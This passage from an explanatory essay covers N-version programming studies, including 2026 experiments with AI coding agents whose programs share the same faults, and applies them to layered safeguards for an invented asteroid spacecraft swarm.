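In the best-known test of this, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran a million more.

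Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened about 127 times if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the mistakes appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first program also failed. Attending the same university doesn't explain the shared mistakes, because the same ones appeared in programs from both universities.

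Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they complained that some of these critics had misdescribed it.

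More testing alone cannot show whether a particular spacecraft's safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 tests, and their failures are independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion tests. At one test a second, that is about one joint failure every 300 years.

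AI has made extra versions much cheaper, but they still tend to fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometrical error. They calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

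Ron and colleagues then grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence for the method. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would have been about 173. Voting easily removed the mistakes that only that program made, but did much less against the mistake that programs shared. The worst groups still failed 419 times.

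Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one helps more than pairing two from the same source. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired thousands of old human-written programs with AI-written ones on three small problems, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. On one problem, with programs that failed once in 100,000 tests on average, pairing two human-written programs cut failures 212-fold, two AI-written programs 119-fold, and one of each 407-fold. If the programs had failed independently, pairing them would have cut failures 100,000-fold. On another problem, a few mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, so the result depends heavily on the task.

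This is a reason not to write all the flight software twice for the invented mission. Knight and Leveson expected that projects would duplicate only their most critical functions anyway. It would be better still for the second safeguard to measure something different. The flight software calculates where a burn will take the craft, while a small circuit only counts how many seconds the valve has been open, so it can't repeat a mistake in the software's geometry.

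### Two safeguards for each hazard

The table gives two safeguards for each hazard. The times are design assumptions for this mission, since no swarm has flown with this combination of safeguards. The burn-time circuit from the earlier example stores 30 seconds of firing time and regains one second every half-hour. It keeps 20 seconds in reserve, which leaves 10 for ordinary burns. In this mission, it releases the reserve when a separate sensor detects something within 100 metres.

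| Hazard | First safeguard | Second safeguard | What would defeat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Passively safe orbits: no reaction needed for 20 days | Checker with its own distance sensor: stops a craft moving at 0.1 m/s in 10 seconds | A wrong burn towards a neighbour that no sensor is facing |
| Lost propellant | Burn-time circuit: 10 seconds | Valve nearer the tank: one second after a sensor detects an unwanted firing | A leak in the tank itself |
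| Bad update | Trial on one craft: two days | Burn-time circuit: 10 seconds | A fault that appears after the trial and makes many small burns |
| Compromised member | Audits by neighbours: one minute | Burn-time circuit: 10 seconds | Four hijacked craft that approve one another and make small burns |
| Long silence | Passively safe orbits: 20 days | Command-loss timer: starts searching for contact after five days | A flat battery that lasts longer than the safe orbits |

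Two of these assumptions are optimistic. The orbits are assumed to stay safe for 20 days, which is three times the longest guarantee in the simulated transfers near Earth and the Moon. Even 20 days would have been too short for Proba-3's Coronagraph, which was silent for 32 days.

The burn-time circuit also appears three times, so one faulty batch of timers could weaken protection against three hazards at once. Buying timers from two suppliers would be a cheap precaution.

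### A faulty update reaches three craft

Suppose engineers send out new flight software with a unit error. An ordinary orbit correction opens the thruster valve for 170 milliseconds, but the new software passes on the number as 170 seconds.

The team updates one craft and watches it for two days, with its thrusters locked as a precaution. Nothing goes wrong, because the craft has no correction to make. The team confirms the update and repeats the trial on two more craft. It then unlocks the thrusters on all three, the day before corrections are due.

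The software checker on each craft came with the same update and has the same unit error, so it approves the burn. Without any other limit, each craft would gain 1.7 metres per second, enough to send it away from the asteroid for good or drop it onto the surface, depending on the direction. But the burn-time circuit cuts the current after 10 seconds. Each craft has then used less than 2 percent of its propellant and is moving 0.1 metres per second faster or slower than planned.

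The three craft remain in orbit, but 24 of the swarm's 45 pairs include at least one of them and are no longer certain to stay apart. In the worst case, with the curvature of the orbits left out, events would run like this:

| Time after the burn starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The circuits close the valves and the craft send a warning |
| 15 minutes | The warning reaches Earth |
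| 30 minutes | The fastest possible reply arrives |
| 42 minutes | Two faulty craft heading for each other collide |
| 83 minutes | A faulty craft hits a healthy one |

The seven healthy craft can avoid a faulty one on their own. If one of them fires for one second soon after the warning, it will be almost 50 metres out of the way by the time the faulty craft arrives. *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* describes a similar step, in which the group drops misbehaving members from its plan and the rest plan again. A collision between two faulty craft is harder to prevent, because neither one's software can be trusted.

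With one contact a day, the warning might not reach anyone until long after the collision, so operators should plan for the first burn after any update to happen during a contact.

### When one safeguard blocks another

Several precautions made this accident worse. Locking the thrusters during the trial kept the craft safe for two days but also hid the fault. The team could have kept the thrusters locked and still found the fault by having the new program calculate a correction without carrying it out, because a command for a 170-second burn would have stood out at once.

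The protection against old software also causes trouble, because each craft began to refuse the previous version once the team confirmed the update. The three craft still hold a good copy of the old program but cannot run it until Earth signs it again. They should have remained able to run it until the new program had completed one real correction.

Audits would not help either, because auditors running the new program would repeat its mistake and auditors running the old one would reject any change in behaviour, even an improvement.

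The thrust limit that saved the craft from being flung out of orbit could also cause a collision. Suppose Earth's permission to run the old program arrives after 36 minutes. The two craft then have working software and six minutes to avoid each other, but they have used up their ordinary thrust allowance. The one second it has regained would move a craft less than 4 metres in that time. Each craft needs 10 seconds of thrust to cancel its unwanted speed, and can get it only because the two are within 100 metres of each other, so the circuit has released the 20-second reserve. If the sensors were facing the wrong way, the circuit would not release the reserve and the craft would collide.

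The faulty program could also have used the reserve. The sensors released it after about 34 minutes, while that program was still running and had another 160 seconds of thrust to command. After cutting a burn short, the circuit should therefore keep the valve closed until the computer has restarted with an approved program.

A mission has to decide such conflicts before launch. For this one, a reasonable order would be:

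1. The total burn-time limit holds in every case, because it is the only protection against software that nobody can trust.
2. Within that limit, escaping from a close neighbour comes before everything else. A craft finishes the escape before it enters safe mode, and may make it even if its neighbours have not audited it recently.
3. Keeping power and radio contact comes next, since a craft without them cannot receive a repair.
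4. Saving propellant comes after that, and measurements come last.

An attacker could exploit the exception that lets an unaudited craft use its reserve. A hijacked craft could approach a neighbour at 0.1 metres per second, unlock its reserve when 100 metres away and accelerate to 0.3 metres per second. It would still need more than five minutes to arrive, and in that time the neighbour could use its own reserve to move about 66 metres aside. The exception is worth the risk at this spacing, but would not be in a formation only 10 metres wide.

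Priorities can also change with distance. In the software that Schetter and colleagues designed, a satellite only watches a neighbour that is far away. If the predicted gap shrinks, it checks more often and sends a warning or makes a small burn. It makes a large burn only when a collision looks likely. Acting early is the best way to avoid a conflict with the thrust limit, because a one-second burn an hour before a predicted collision achieves more than a 20-second burn in the last minute.

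### What the checklist finds missing

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. Four cover ethics, law, whether anyone can analyse a failure, and whether users can stop unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, with one question on each for a single robot and one for the whole swarm. They apply the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour. They acknowledge that the checklist is a starting point. It has no question about whether a safeguard acts in time or blocks another, but it still exposes gaps in the invented mission.

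When a faulty craft restarts, it may erase the record of what its software was doing, and nobody can collect the craft to examine it. Hunt and Hauert suggest a recorder like an aircraft's "black box". The burn-time circuit could record each burn it cuts off in a small memory that the main computer cannot change, and neighbouring craft could keep the logs they receive for audits.

The question about user control is easy to answer in the harbour, where an operator broadcasts one message and the robots gather in a corner for collection. Gathering the craft at the asteroid would be dangerous. Operators there need at least three separate orders: lock the thrusters, return to the old software, and spread out.

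In a swarm, several healthy craft may dodge the same intruder and hit one another, a danger the hazard table leaves out. A fixed rule could prevent this. For example, if two planned escape paths cross, the craft with the lower number goes first and the other chooses a different path.

The mission also has no protection against being wrong about the asteroid. In the harbour, faulty readings could let pollution go unnoticed or raise a false alarm. Here, ten identical cameras with the same calibration error could consistently place a boulder field in the wrong spot on the map, and a later lander might rely on that map. Every safeguard in the table limits how the craft move, so none would catch this error. Putting a different camera on one or two of the craft might reveal it.
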